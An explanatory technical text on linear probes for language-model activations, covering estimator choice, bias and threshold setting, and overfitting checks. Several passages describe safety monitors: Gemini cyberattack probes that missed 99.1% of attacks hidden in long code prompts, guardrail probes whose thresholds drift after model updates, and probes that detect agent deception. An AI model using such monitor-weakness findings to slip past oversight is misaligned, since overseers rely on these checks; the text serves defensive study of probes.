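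When the classes are separable, the length of the weight vector mainly reflects how long training ran or how strong the penalty was. Soudry and colleagues show something similar in an image-recognition network trained without a penalty, where the length of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5 between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the data. The error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on them more than doubled, because longer weights make the remaining mistakes more confident. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, therefore recommends describing such a classifier by its direction after normalisation.

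With a strong penalty, the length of the weight vector is also proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the fraction of tokens in the positive class. About 9% of the tokens in the GPT-J study begin with S, which gives a factor of 0.083. For a letter that begins only 100 of the 46,893 tokens, the factor is 0.0021, so the weight vector would be about 39 times shorter than the one for S, given the same distance between the class means. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because a few positive examples contribute little to each gradient step.

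The five shortest first-letter vectors that Watkins and Bloom report all belong to uncommon letters. Full training without a penalty would probably have given these letters long vectors, because the weight vectors of separable classes keep growing, and a hundred or so tokens are easy to separate from the rest in 4,096 dimensions even if the embeddings encode nothing about the letter. The short vectors suggest that training stopped early or included a penalty, so their lengths may reflect the number of tokens more than how GPT-J represents the letters.

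Better separation is a more likely reason than the number of tokens for every first-letter vector being longer than every letter-presence vector, and the higher F1 scores of the first-letter probes support it. The number of tokens cannot explain the difference, because all tokens that begin with a letter also contain it. The first-letter class is therefore always smaller, which would tend to make its vector shorter. The post's suggestion about word meanings would need different evidence.

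Among the letter-presence probes, five of the six shortest vectors belong to vowels and the sixth to Q. The vowel probes may be shorter because a vowel's presence is harder to read from the embedding, so tokens with and without the vowel overlap more. Rarity doesn't explain the shorter vectors, since vowels are common. Watkins and Bloom pass on a suggestion from GPT-4 that a vowel's probe may be shorter because it spreads its influence over many dimensions, but spreading does not shorten a vector, since (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5.

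A fairer comparison would use probes that were all trained to convergence with the same penalty and number of positive tokens. It would also multiply each length by the standard deviation of the tokens' positions along w, which removes the effect of the units.

### Comparing estimators on the same data

In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared three of the four estimators: the mean difference, the logistic probe and the hinge-loss SVM. They used two sets of social media questions that human annotators had labelled as rhetorical or as requests for information. RQ has 4,997 questions from Twitter, and SRAQ has 971 from Reddit. For each text, they took the activations at the last token in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B and reduced them to the 64 directions with the most variance. They then fitted the three estimators at each layer.

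The performance measure was AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. On the Twitter questions, the logistic and SVM probes reached 0.85 to 0.9, compared with about 0.8 for the mean difference in the deeper layers. On the Reddit questions, training improved AUROC only slightly.

The logistic and SVM directions had a cosine similarity close to 1 at every layer, and they ranked the texts in nearly the same order. The mean-difference direction had a cosine similarity with these trained probes that was mostly below 0.7 on the Twitter questions and around 0.5, an angle of about 60 degrees, on the Reddit questions.

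Probes with similar AUROC therefore need not rank the same texts highly. Yao and colleagues compared the top 20% of texts under the mean difference with the top 20% under a trained probe. The number of texts in both lists divided by the number in either was about 0.25, so the lists shared about 40% of their texts. Two random lists would share 20%. At the bottom of the rankings, where the most clearly informational questions were, the lists shared about two thirds of their texts.

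Changing the training data had a larger effect than changing the estimator. Directions fitted on one dataset still reached an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, but the cosine similarity between the two datasets' directions was typically only 0.2 to 0.4. Yao and colleagues ranked the Reddit texts with each dataset's mean difference at one layer of Qwen3-32B. The Reddit direction's top text came 15th under the Twitter direction, and its third text came 240th. Long arguments built around rhetorical questions tended to rank higher under the Reddit direction, and short, punchy arguments under the Twitter direction. The top 1% of texts averaged 189 tokens under the Reddit direction and 126 under the Twitter one.

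Yao and colleagues conclude that the models encode rhetorical questions along several directions that reflect different cues. The examples make this plausible, but part of the disagreement could be noise, particularly on the Reddit questions, where the probes had only 384 training examples.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of noise directly in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They used pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, on 25 topics in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They repeatedly split the 15 evaluation topics into two groups, fitted a direction on each group, and computed the cosine similarity between the two directions. The mean differences from the two groups agreed better than the logistic weight vectors did in all 23 combinations of model, language and activation extraction method that they could compare.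 The confidence interval for the gap excluded zero in 17 of these.

Each group contained only about 30 pairs, and Said and colleagues tried only one penalty setting, so the evidence for this result is strongest for small datasets. The result fits the formulas, since two means are easier to estimate than the correlations among thousands of coordinates. But even the mean difference can be unreliable. For Yoruba text in the smallest Gemma 4 model, the two groups' mean differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.10, although a logistic probe on the same activations was right 62.5% of the time.

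Good agreement doesn't guarantee the right direction either. When Said and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens in one layer of AfroLlama, a model for African languages, the Yoruba mean differences agreed at 0.94. But the direction had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the one that separated long messages from short ones.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested whether a single direction can do as well as a full logistic probe. It used 1,024-dimensional activations from Qwen3-0.6B for 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions. Three classifiers reached an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99.75% at their best layers: the position along the mean difference, the position along the logistic weight vector, and the full logistic probe.

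Nabi takes this as evidence that one dimension is enough to separate the two groups. The logistic direction and the full probe always rank the examples identically, so their match doesn't support that claim. The match between the mean difference and the probe is better evidence, but it is still weak because the task was so easy. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts was 96% accurate.

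The mean difference and the logistic weight vector did point in different directions. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.85 over the layers. It fell from about 0.99 in the first layer to roughly 0.75 in the middle layers, where both directions still classified almost perfectly. Nabi also refitted the directions on a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity between the new and old mean differences averaged only 0.45, while the AUROC of the refitted probes remained 1.00. A direction fitted to one version of a model may therefore be wrong for a later one.

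### Choosing an estimator

The mean difference is the safest starting point when examples are few or when a researcher plans to compare directions across samples. It has no settings to tune, and its length is the distance between the class means. But it ignores correlated noise, which can reduce accuracy considerably, as it did on the Twitter questions.

Linear discriminant analysis corrects for that noise, but it needs enough data to estimate Σ. For GPT-J's embeddings, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and there are only 46,893 tokens, or about 11 per dimension. The main problem is directions in which the embeddings hardly vary, because inverting Σ magnifies any error in their estimated variance. Adding a constant to the diagonal, as in the penalty example, reduces this effect. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead computes the correction within the 200 directions of greatest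 variance, out of 2,304. It uses the corrected vector only to measure accuracy, and keeps the plain mean difference for its analysis of how a model builds up the property.

Logistic regression is the natural choice for classifying new examples from the same source or obtaining probabilities, if there are enough held-out examples to choose the penalty. It doesn't require an explicit estimate of Σ, and adjusting the penalty can move the direction anywhere between the mean difference and one fully corrected for Σ.

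The SVM has a clear geometric objective, and distant examples that are already on the correct side don't affect it. In the hard-margin version, though, a few mislabelled or unusual examples near the boundary can determine the direction. The SVM also doesn't produce probabilities, so *Probing the Geometry of Truth* fits a separate curve to its scores. The SVM and logistic directions matched closely in the rhetorical-question study, so the choice between them will often matter less than the penalty.

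Computing the mean difference alongside a trained probe takes almost no extra compute. If the two directions have a high cosine similarity, the conclusions are unlikely to depend on the choice of estimator. A low similarity could come from correlated features, sampling noise or a few influential examples, and refitting both on separate halves of the data can show how much of the gap is noise.

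## Setting the bias

The estimators in the previous section give a direction, and the bias sets where the boundary lies along it. Changing the bias shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking of the examples stays the same. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't change, but accuracy can rise or fall by tens of percentage points.

Logistic regression learns a bias together with the weights, whereas the mean difference does not provide one. In both cases, a researcher can set or change the bias without retraining.

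### The bias for two normal classes

Suppose the embeddings in each class follow a normal distribution, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same covariance matrix Σ. Let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of positive and negative examples. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds that an embedding x is positive are

ln(π₊/π₋) + ln p₊(x) − ln p₋(x),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probability densities of the two classes. Apart from a constant that both classes share, the logarithm of a normal density is −½(x − μ) · Σ⁻¹(x − μ). Subtracting one class from the other cancels the term x · Σ⁻¹x and leaves

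w · x − ½ w · (μ₊ + μ₋), with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

These are the weights of linear discriminant analysis. The bias collects everything that does not depend on x:

b = −½ w · (μ₊ + μ₋) + ln(π₊/π₋).

On its own, the midpoint term, −½ w · (μ₊ + μ₋), places the boundary halfway between the class means. The frequency term, ln(π₊/π₋), is the log-odds of a positive before considering the embedding. Both classes have the same density at the midpoint, so an embedding there is no evidence either way and the score equals the frequency term.

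For example, suppose Σ is the identity matrix, the positive class mean is (3.5, 3) and the negative class mean is (0.5, −1). Then w = (3, 4), the midpoint is (2, 1), and the midpoint term is −10. If the classes are equally common, the frequency term is zero and b = −10, which gives the probe from the earlier examples. If there are ten negatives for every positive, the frequency term is ln(1/10) ≈ −2.3 and b ≈ −12.3. Since w has length 5, the boundary moves 2.3/5 ≈ 0.46 units towards the positive mean, which shrinks the yes region.

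### The negative biases in GPT-J

Watkins and Bloom describe the negative biases of their 26 first-letter probes as "presumably due to data imbalance". For S, the frequency term is the −2.3 calculated earlier. S is the most common first letter, so the term is more negative for the other 25 letters. A letter that begins only 100 tokens would have a frequency term of −6.1.

The sign of a bias doesn't show that the frequency term caused it, because centring the embeddings can change that sign without affecting the classes. Writing μ for the mean of the tokens that the probe was fitted on, and expressing the midpoint relative to μ, gives

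b = −w · μ − (½ − π₊)G + ln(π₊/π₋),

where G = w · (μ₊ − μ₋) is the gap between the two classes' mean scores. When positives are the minority, the last two terms are both negative. The term with G appears because μ is close to the mean of the larger class, so the midpoint lies farther along w. If G were 10, this term would contribute −4.1 to the bias for S, more than the frequency term does.

The centroid term, −w · μ, can be positive or negative, and when the weight vectors are as long as GPT-J's, it can easily outweigh the frequency term for S.

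Training also tends to split the effect of imbalance between b and w. Every embedding contains the large shared component μ, so the part of w along μ adds nearly the same amount to every score, just as the bias does. If plain gradient descent started from zero and lowered all the scores because most tokens are negatives, it would reduce w · μ by about |μ|² = 2.94 for each unit it took off b. Only about a quarter of the total reduction would be in b.

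Consistent with this account, the post reports that for most tokens, only one of the 26 cosine similarities with the probe vectors is positive, and the others are slightly negative. This suggests that w · μ is negative for most of the probes, which makes the centroid term positive. The negative biases would then have to come from the other two terms, which are negative because positive examples are rare. Watkins and Bloom are therefore probably right that the imbalance makes the biases negative, but the size of b would be a poor measure of that imbalance.

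A researcher could test the formula by computing w · μ₊ and w · μ₋ for each probe from the embeddings, averaging them to get the midpoint's position, and adding that average to b. If the formula holds, the sum is −2.30 for S and follows ln(π₊/π₋) across the 26 letters. Another test is to retrain the S probe on all 4,266 S tokens and an equal number of others. The frequency term is then zero, so the sum should be close to zero.

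### When the class frequencies change

Researchers often train a probe on equal numbers of positives and negatives and then use it where positives are rare. If only the frequencies differ, the weights remain right and the bias needs one correction:

new b = old b + ln(odds in use) − ln(odds in training).

With 1:1 training data and one positive per 1,000 examples in use, the correction is ln(1/999) − ln(1) = −6.9. A score of 5, which meant a 99.3% probability of yes in training, becomes −1.9, or 13%. In the two-dimensional example, applying the probe to a million cases would have these results:

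| Bias | Boundary's position along w | Positives found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2.0 | 994 of 1,000 | 6,203 of 999,000 |
| −16.9 | 3.4 | 868 of 1,000 | 52 of 999,000 |

The correction reduces total errors from 6,209 to 184, although the probe misses more positives. Statisticians have long studied this situation, known as label shift. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites a method by Saerens and colleagues for adjusting a classifier's outputs to new frequencies, and one by Lipton and colleagues for detecting and correcting the shift from any classifier's predictions.

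The correction assumes that each class has the same distribution of embeddings in use as in training, and that the scores are true log-odds. Overconfident probes violate the second assumption. If the weights and bias in the example were twice as large, subtracting 6.9 would move the boundary only half as far and leave about 700 false positives.

Such overconfidence is common. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained logistic probes on the activations of four open models to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical questions. They measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by their predicted probability and averages the difference between that probability and the share that are positive. The error averaged 0.341, or 34 percentage points. Platt scaling, which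 fits a logistic curve to the scores on separate labelled data, reduced it to 0.135. This scaling should come before any correction for frequencies.

If one kind of error is worse than the other, the best bias shifts in the same way. When a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss, the best bias is lower by ln 10 ≈ 2.3. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error on validation data, with a weight of 50 on the false positive rate for ordinary prompts and 5 on the share of attacks missed. The weights apply to rates, so the number of examples in each class doesn't matter. If a probe trained on balanced classes gave the true log-odds, this rule would also lower its bias by 2.3.

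### A threshold for a fixed false positive rate

A researcher can also collect ordinary data that contain no positives, score them, and set the threshold so that the probe flags a chosen share, often 1%. This method doesn't use estimates of how common positives are or how much each kind of error matters. If the threshold on w · x is T, the bias is −T.

Shire and Kim apply this to probes that flag harmful prompts. They score either 1,000 or 5,000 harmless prompts and choose the lowest threshold that at most 1% of the scores reach. The method doesn't assume normal distributions or calibrated scores, and it needs no harmful prompts. But the threshold depends on the few highest scores. With 1,000 prompts, it is close to the tenth-highest score, and chance alone could put the true false positive rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

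The share of positives that the probe then catches can be much lower than its AUROC. AUROC is that share averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so false positive rates below 2% contribute at most 0.02 to it. A probe could have an AUROC of 0.98 and catch no positives at a false positive rate of 2%.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, ran recorded sessions of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a linear probe on that model's activations to detect falsification. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the sessions with falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

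Other deception probes have done much better. According to Shire and Kim, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) obtained an AUROC above 0.998 on one model when comparing deceptive responses with control responses. On one dataset, a threshold that flagged 1% of the controls missed 4% of the deceptive responses. Shire and Kim's harmful-prompt probes fall between these results. Before any model update, the probes with an AUROC of about 0.92 detected around 40% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, and those with an AUROC of about 0.98 detected 71 to 83%.

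A false positive rate of 1% can be too high. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a million prompts would produce about 10,000 false positives and at most 1,000 correct detections.

### The midpoint and a bias of zero

Mishra and colleagues also tested a mean-difference probe with its boundary at the midpoint of the projected class means, so b = −½ w · (μ₊ + μ₋). This is the formula for normally distributed classes without the frequency term. It suits their test data because the two classes are equally frequent, with one correct and one incorrect answer for each medical fact.

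A boundary at the midpoint gives both classes the same error rate if their scores are normally distributed with the same spread. In the two-dimensional example, both error rates are 0.6%. If the positives' standard deviation along w were 3 instead of 1, the same boundary would misclassify 20% of the positives and still only 0.6% of the negatives.

Some researchers leave out the bias. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B sequences of numbers drawn from normal distributions and trained a probe to identify which of nine means the distribution had. They set b to zero for simplicity and report that this did not seem to affect performance. Their probe computes nine scores and picks the highest, so adding the same bias to all nine would not change its choice. If the activations also share a large component, as GPT-J's embeddings do, the weights can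 use it in place of a bias.

For a probe with a single yes-or-no score, the formula gives b = 0 if the classes are equally common and the embeddings are centred, because the midpoint is then the origin. On uncentred data, b = 0 can cause many errors. In the two-dimensional example, setting b to zero while keeping w = (3, 4) would turn 31% of the negatives into false positives. Retraining without a bias could recover some of the accuracy, but only by changing the direction of w. A researcher who wants to interpret the direction should therefore centre the embeddings or let the probe learn a bias, even if accuracy is the same without one.

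### Thresholds after a model update

A threshold can stop working even when the direction still separates the classes well. Suppose every point in the two-dimensional example shifts 2.5 units along w. Every score rises by 12.5 and AUROC remains 0.9998, but the negatives' mean is now on the boundary, so half of the negatives are now false positives. Balanced accuracy falls from 99.4% to 75%.

Shire and Kim found smaller versions of this effect in real models. They trained logistic probes for harmful prompts on one version of a model, set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, and applied the same weights, bias and threshold to the next version, using the same prompts. In 10 of their 18 main comparisons the false positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

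The largest increase came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version. The false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, and the detection rate rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, because harmless and harmful prompts both scored higher. Going from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of the instruction-tuned model had the opposite effect. The detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

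This can happen even when very little of a model's change lies along w. Shire and Kim trained Mistral-7B for 25 more steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and measured how far the mean activation of harmless prompts moved. In standardised coordinates it moved 51 units. The cosine similarity between this shift and the probe direction was only 0.041, so the mean moved about 2.1 units along w, and the detection rate rose by 27 percentage points. The same amount of training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, moved the mean 29 units with a cosine similarity of −0.001, or about 0.04 units along w, and the detection rate rose by only 4 percentage points.

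The threshold is easy to correct if the harmless prompts are still available. Shire and Kim ran them through the updated model and reset the threshold, which brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons where they tested this. Resetting it needs no new labels, but it can't restore lost separation. For the Mistral-7B update with the largest increase, detection at the reset threshold was 35.1%, down from the original 39.6%.

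### Thresholds under a change of data

Changes in the data are harder to correct for because the old examples may no longer be representative. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, warns that curated instruction datasets can differ substantially from real chatbot conversations. A threshold that gives the intended false positive rate on curated data may give a very different rate on real conversations.

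The medical study tested a change of writing style. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on questions and answers in textbook prose, then tested them on the same held-out facts in that style and three others. For each style they found the cutoff on the probe's stated probability that maximised the detection rate minus the false positive rate. The results for Llama-3-8B were as follows, with each cutoff also converted to a score:

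| Writing style | AUROC | Best cutoff | Equivalent score | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Patient | 0.73 | 0.97 | 3.5 | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.68 | 1.00 | Above 5 | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| Colloquial | 0.70 | 0.04 | −3.2 | 63.0% | 68.0% |

The best cutoff varies widely, but using it instead of 0.5 adds only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points of accuracy. Even this gain is optimistic, because Mishra and colleagues chose the cutoff on the test data. They also chose the best layer separately for each style, so some of the variation in cutoff may come from comparing different probes. Most of the accuracy lost outside the textbook style comes from weaker separation between the classes, which changing the bias cannot fix.

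The cutoff had a larger effect on F1 in some of the other models. On clinical notes, the Gemma-3-4B probe had an F1 of only 0.19 at the standard cutoff of 0.5, because it rejected most of the correct answers. Its F1 rose to 0.61 at its best cutoff, which was close to zero. The probe's direction was only moderately informative on these notes, with an AUROC of 0.61.

The Gemini study shows how a threshold can fail in conditions close to real use. Its findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. One baseline was a linear probe that averaged its score over all the tokens in a prompt. At the threshold chosen on short prompts, it flagged 1.05% of short ordinary prompts and missed 13.7% of short attacks. When Kramár and colleagues hid attacks in very long prompts consisting mostly of computer code, the probe missed 99.1% of the attacks. It flagged only 0.5% of long ordinary prompts,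 so its false positive rate did not reveal the problem.

Averaging is probably the cause, since a short request barely affects a mean over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Another baseline used the highest value of a moving average of a linear probe's scores. It missed 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts, probably because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high value by accident. The errors at one threshold don't show how much a different threshold would help either probe. Kramár and colleagues instead changed how the probe combines its tokens. The nonlinear design they selected missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long ordinary prompts.

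If a probe separates the classes less well in a new setting, retraining it on some examples from that setting can help more than changing the threshold. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that adding even a small number of labelled samples from the deployment setting significantly improved a probe trained on synthetic data.

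## Checking that the separation is not an effect of high dimension

With enough dimensions, a hyperplane can separate almost any two groups of points, including groups picked at random, so a probe's high score on its training tokens does not by itself show that the embeddings encode a property. Whether this could explain a result depends on the number of dimensions, the number of examples and the size of the smaller class.

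### How many points a hyperplane can separate

Suppose a probe has to give every positive example a score of exactly +1 and every negative example a score of −1. Each example then contributes one equation, w · x + b = ±1. A probe on GPT-J's embeddings has 4,097 unknowns, which are the 4,096 weights and the bias. Up to 4,097 of these equations normally have an exact solution whatever the signs, so a hyperplane can normally separate up to 4,097 embeddings under any labelling.

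Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how this ability declines as the number of points grows. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Let C(p, N) be the number of labellings of p points that a hyperplane through the origin in N dimensions can separate. When a new point joins the set, each of these labellings extends to it in at least one way. It extends in two ways if some separating hyperplane passes exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(p, N − 1) of the labellings. Therefore

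C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1),

and repeating the step back to a single point gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [C(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

A bias counts as one extra dimension, so for a linear probe, N is the number of weights plus one. The theorem requires only that the points be in general position, which for a probe in the plane means that no three lie on one line.

A probe in the plane has three parameters. It can separate three points under all 8 labellings, four points under 14 of 16, and six points under half of the 64. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that fail give one diagonal pair one label and the other pair the other label.

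Dividing C(p, N) by the total number of labellings, 2ᵖ, gives the probability of at most N − 1 heads in p − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This probability is exactly one half when p = 2N, or two points per free parameter, which is 8,194 embeddings for GPT-J. The share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate falls sharply around this number, from about 98% for 8,000 embeddings to about 1% for 8,400.

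The 46,893 tokens in the GPT-J study are far above the threshold. If a coin toss decided each token's label, the chance that a hyperplane could separate the two classes would be less than 1 in 10⁸⁰⁰⁰. A typical probing set of 1,000 examples is far below the threshold for 4,096-dimensional activations, so a probe could reach perfect training accuracy whatever the labels were. Reducing the dimension lowers the threshold. In the rhetorical-question study, Yao and colleagues kept only 64 directions, which puts the threshold at 130 examples, and even their smaller dataset had 384 training examples.

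When a probe cannot fit random labels perfectly, it can still fit them partly. If 46,893 tokens were labelled by coin toss, a least-squares probe trained on them would classify about 62% of them correctly.

### Why rare classes are easier to separate

Cover's count gives every labelling equal weight, and nearly all labellings of a large set split it almost evenly. Letter classes are much less balanced, which makes them easier to separate by chance.

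We can draw 46,893 random vectors of length 1, whose directions are uniformly distributed in a 4,096-dimensional space, and pick 100 of them at random as the positive class. We then classify a vector x as positive if w · x is above 0.5, where w is the sum of those 100 vectors.

The dot product of two such vectors has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√4096 = 1/64. For a negative vector, w · x is the sum of 100 of these products, so its standard deviation is √100/64 ≈ 0.156. For a positive vector, the sum includes the vector's dot product with itself, which is 1, so w · x has a mean of 1 and nearly the same standard deviation.

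The threshold is 3.2 standard deviations from both means. A normal variable exceeds its mean by that much with probability 0.00069, so the 46,793 negatives produce about 32 false positives, while the classifier will most likely find all 100 positives. This gives

F1 = 2 × 100 / (2 × 100 + 32) ≈ 0.86

without any fitting. Raising the threshold to 0.6 leaves about three false positives and increases F1 to 0.98.

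The method fails for a random class as large as the one for S:

| | 100 positives | 4,266 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.156 | 1.02 |
| Positives found | 100 | 2,900 |
| False positives | 32 | 13,300 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

Each positive's dot product with itself is still 1, but the noise from the other positives is now just as large. No other threshold raises F1 above about 0.32.

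Gardner (1987) calculated how many patterns a neural network can store when the classes differ in size. She measured the imbalance by m, the average of values that are each +1 or −1, and found that this capacity increases with m². For a probe's labels, m² is 0 when the classes are the same size and approaches 1 when one class is very rare.

For random labels on evenly spread vectors, the limit has a geometric form. Choose a direction without regard to the labels, and let Z be a vector's position along it in standard deviations, which is approximately normal. With a boundary at position t, a positive is on the wrong side by t − Z if Z is less than t, and a negative is on the wrong side by Z − t if Z is greater than t. In large samples, a hyperplane in d dimensions can almost certainly separate p vectors if

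d/p > the minimum over t of π₊ E[max(0, t − Z)²] + π₋ E[max(0, Z − t)²],

where E is the average over Z, and π₊ and π₋ are the shares of the two classes. If the classes are equal, the best t is 0 and both averages are ½, so p must be below 2d, as in Cover's result. A rare positive class lets the boundary move out to where few negatives are on the wrong side, which lowers the minimum and raises the limit on p:

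| Share of positives | Vectors per dimension | Limit in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 8,200 |
| 9.1%, as for S | 4.1 | 17,000 |
| 2.0% | 11.5 | 47,000 |
| 0.21%, or 100 tokens in GPT-J's set | 64 | 260,000 |

With 46,893 tokens, a hyperplane could therefore perfectly separate almost any random set of up to about 940 tokens from all the others.

Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, but this alone doesn't change the limit. Stretching the space leaves the same labellings separable, because rescaling the weights compensates for it. But stretching can make the separating hyperplane much harder for gradient descent to find, so a briefly trained probe may fit random labels less well than the formula allows.

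### Overfitting in the GPT-J study

Watkins and Bloom don't investigate whether their probes overfit, because they wanted to know whether GPT-J uses the probe directions and considered performance on other datasets irrelevant to that. But overfitting matters for interpreting a direction. If a probe has memorised 100 tokens, its weight vector is roughly a sum of their embeddings, so those tokens would be most closely aligned with it even if the class were random.

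For S, overfitting can't be the main explanation. The F1 scores of the earlier MLPs ranged from about 0.83 to 0.94, and the linear probes did about as well or better. On a random class of 4,266 tokens, a least-squares probe would reach an F1 of only about 0.35 on its training data. But for letters that begin only a few hundred tokens, a well-fitted probe could reach a high F1 on the whole vocabulary even with random labels.

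The linear probes beat the MLPs only on the four rarest letters, which fits this pattern because small classes are the easiest to memorise. Differences in the data could also contribute. Kaushal and Mahowald balanced their classes, so for a letter found in 600 tokens they would have had 1,200 examples and trained on about 960. A linear probe trained on the full vocabulary would have had tens of thousands more negatives.

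The F1 scores are also hard to compare because the class frequencies differ. A classifier that finds 94% of positives and wrongly accepts 6% of negatives has an F1 of 0.94 on balanced data. If only 2% of the tokens are positive, the same classifier has an F1 of 0.39, because most of the tokens it accepts are negatives. A linear probe with an F1 near 0.94 on the whole vocabulary must therefore accept a far smaller share of the negatives, which it could do either by finding a real regularity or by memorising.

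The case that embeddings encode spelling doesn't depend on these scores, because the MLPs and the linear probes of Acharya and colleagues both succeeded on held-out data. It is still uncertain how much of each rare letter's direction in GPT-J reflects the letter and how much reflects the particular tokens in its class.

### Held-out tokens

The most direct check is to test the probe on tokens that were not used to fit it. If 20 of the 100 random positives are left out of the sum that forms w, their scores have a mean of 0, like those of the negatives. The classifier would label each of them positive with a probability of about 0.0002, so its F1 on held-out tokens would be close to zero.

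A random split of the vocabulary can make the test too easy, because "cat", " cat", "Cat" and " Cat" can each have their own row in the embedding table. These variants begin with the same letter and tend to have similar embeddings, so a probe that has memorised one may classify the others correctly. If 80% of tokens are used for training, a test token with three variants has a 99% chance of having at least one of them in the training set. To prevent this, a researcher can group tokens that match after removing leading spaces and converting to lower case, add inflected forms such as "cats" to the base word's group, and assign each group entirely to training or test.

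Another experiment by Kaushal and Mahowald shows how much repeated tokens can raise a score when they are only partly controlled for. They trained classifiers to decide whether one token is a substring of another, as "ome" is of "some". They kept each longer token on one side of the split, but the shorter ones could appear on both. With random vectors in place of embeddings, the classifier scored 70.03, where guessing would score about 50, because it could learn that "en" is a substring of many tokens and "emies" of few. With GPT-J's embeddings, it scored 86.56, so only about 17 of the roughly 37 points above guessing are attributable to the embeddings.

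Rare letters also leave few positives for testing. If a letter begins 100 tokens and a fifth are held out, a recall of 90% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Five-fold cross-validation, which trains five probes and holds out a different fifth for each, tests each of the 100 tokens once and reduces the standard error to about 3 points.

### Control tasks with random labels

Held-out accuracy can still reflect memorisation if the same word appears many times in the data, as it does when researchers probe activations from running text. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it at every occurrence of the word. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising individual words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy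 on this control task.

They tested this on part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags and activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with rank limited to 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

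The large MLP was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it was much better at memorising random labels. Even the linear probe learned most of those labels, so linearity alone doesn't rule out memorisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or hidden units during training to limit overfitting, did not reliably make the MLPs more selective.

Selectivity also depends on the vectors being probed. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this dependence as an objection. In its experiments, all three probing methods were substantially less accurate on the control task with a randomly initialised model than with a trained one. A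 high control score therefore reflects both how accessible word identity is and how much the probe can memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task always gives a word the same label, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. The best strategy in the control task is to memorise every word's label and guess the most frequent label for new words, which is unlike tagging real language. These objections make selectivity a poor universal score for ranking probes, but the control task still shows whether a given probe could have succeeded by memorising.

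The control needs adapting for token embeddings because each token appears only once in the table. If every token has its own random label, accuracy on held-out tokens will be at chance however much the probe memorises. For the GPT-J study, a more useful control would be to retrain each letter's probe on a random class of the same size and compute F1 on the same tokens. This would show how much of the published F1 could come from fitting alone. A researcher could also give each group of variants one random label and split the tokens without keeping groups together. Any held-out accuracy above chance would then measure leakage between variants.

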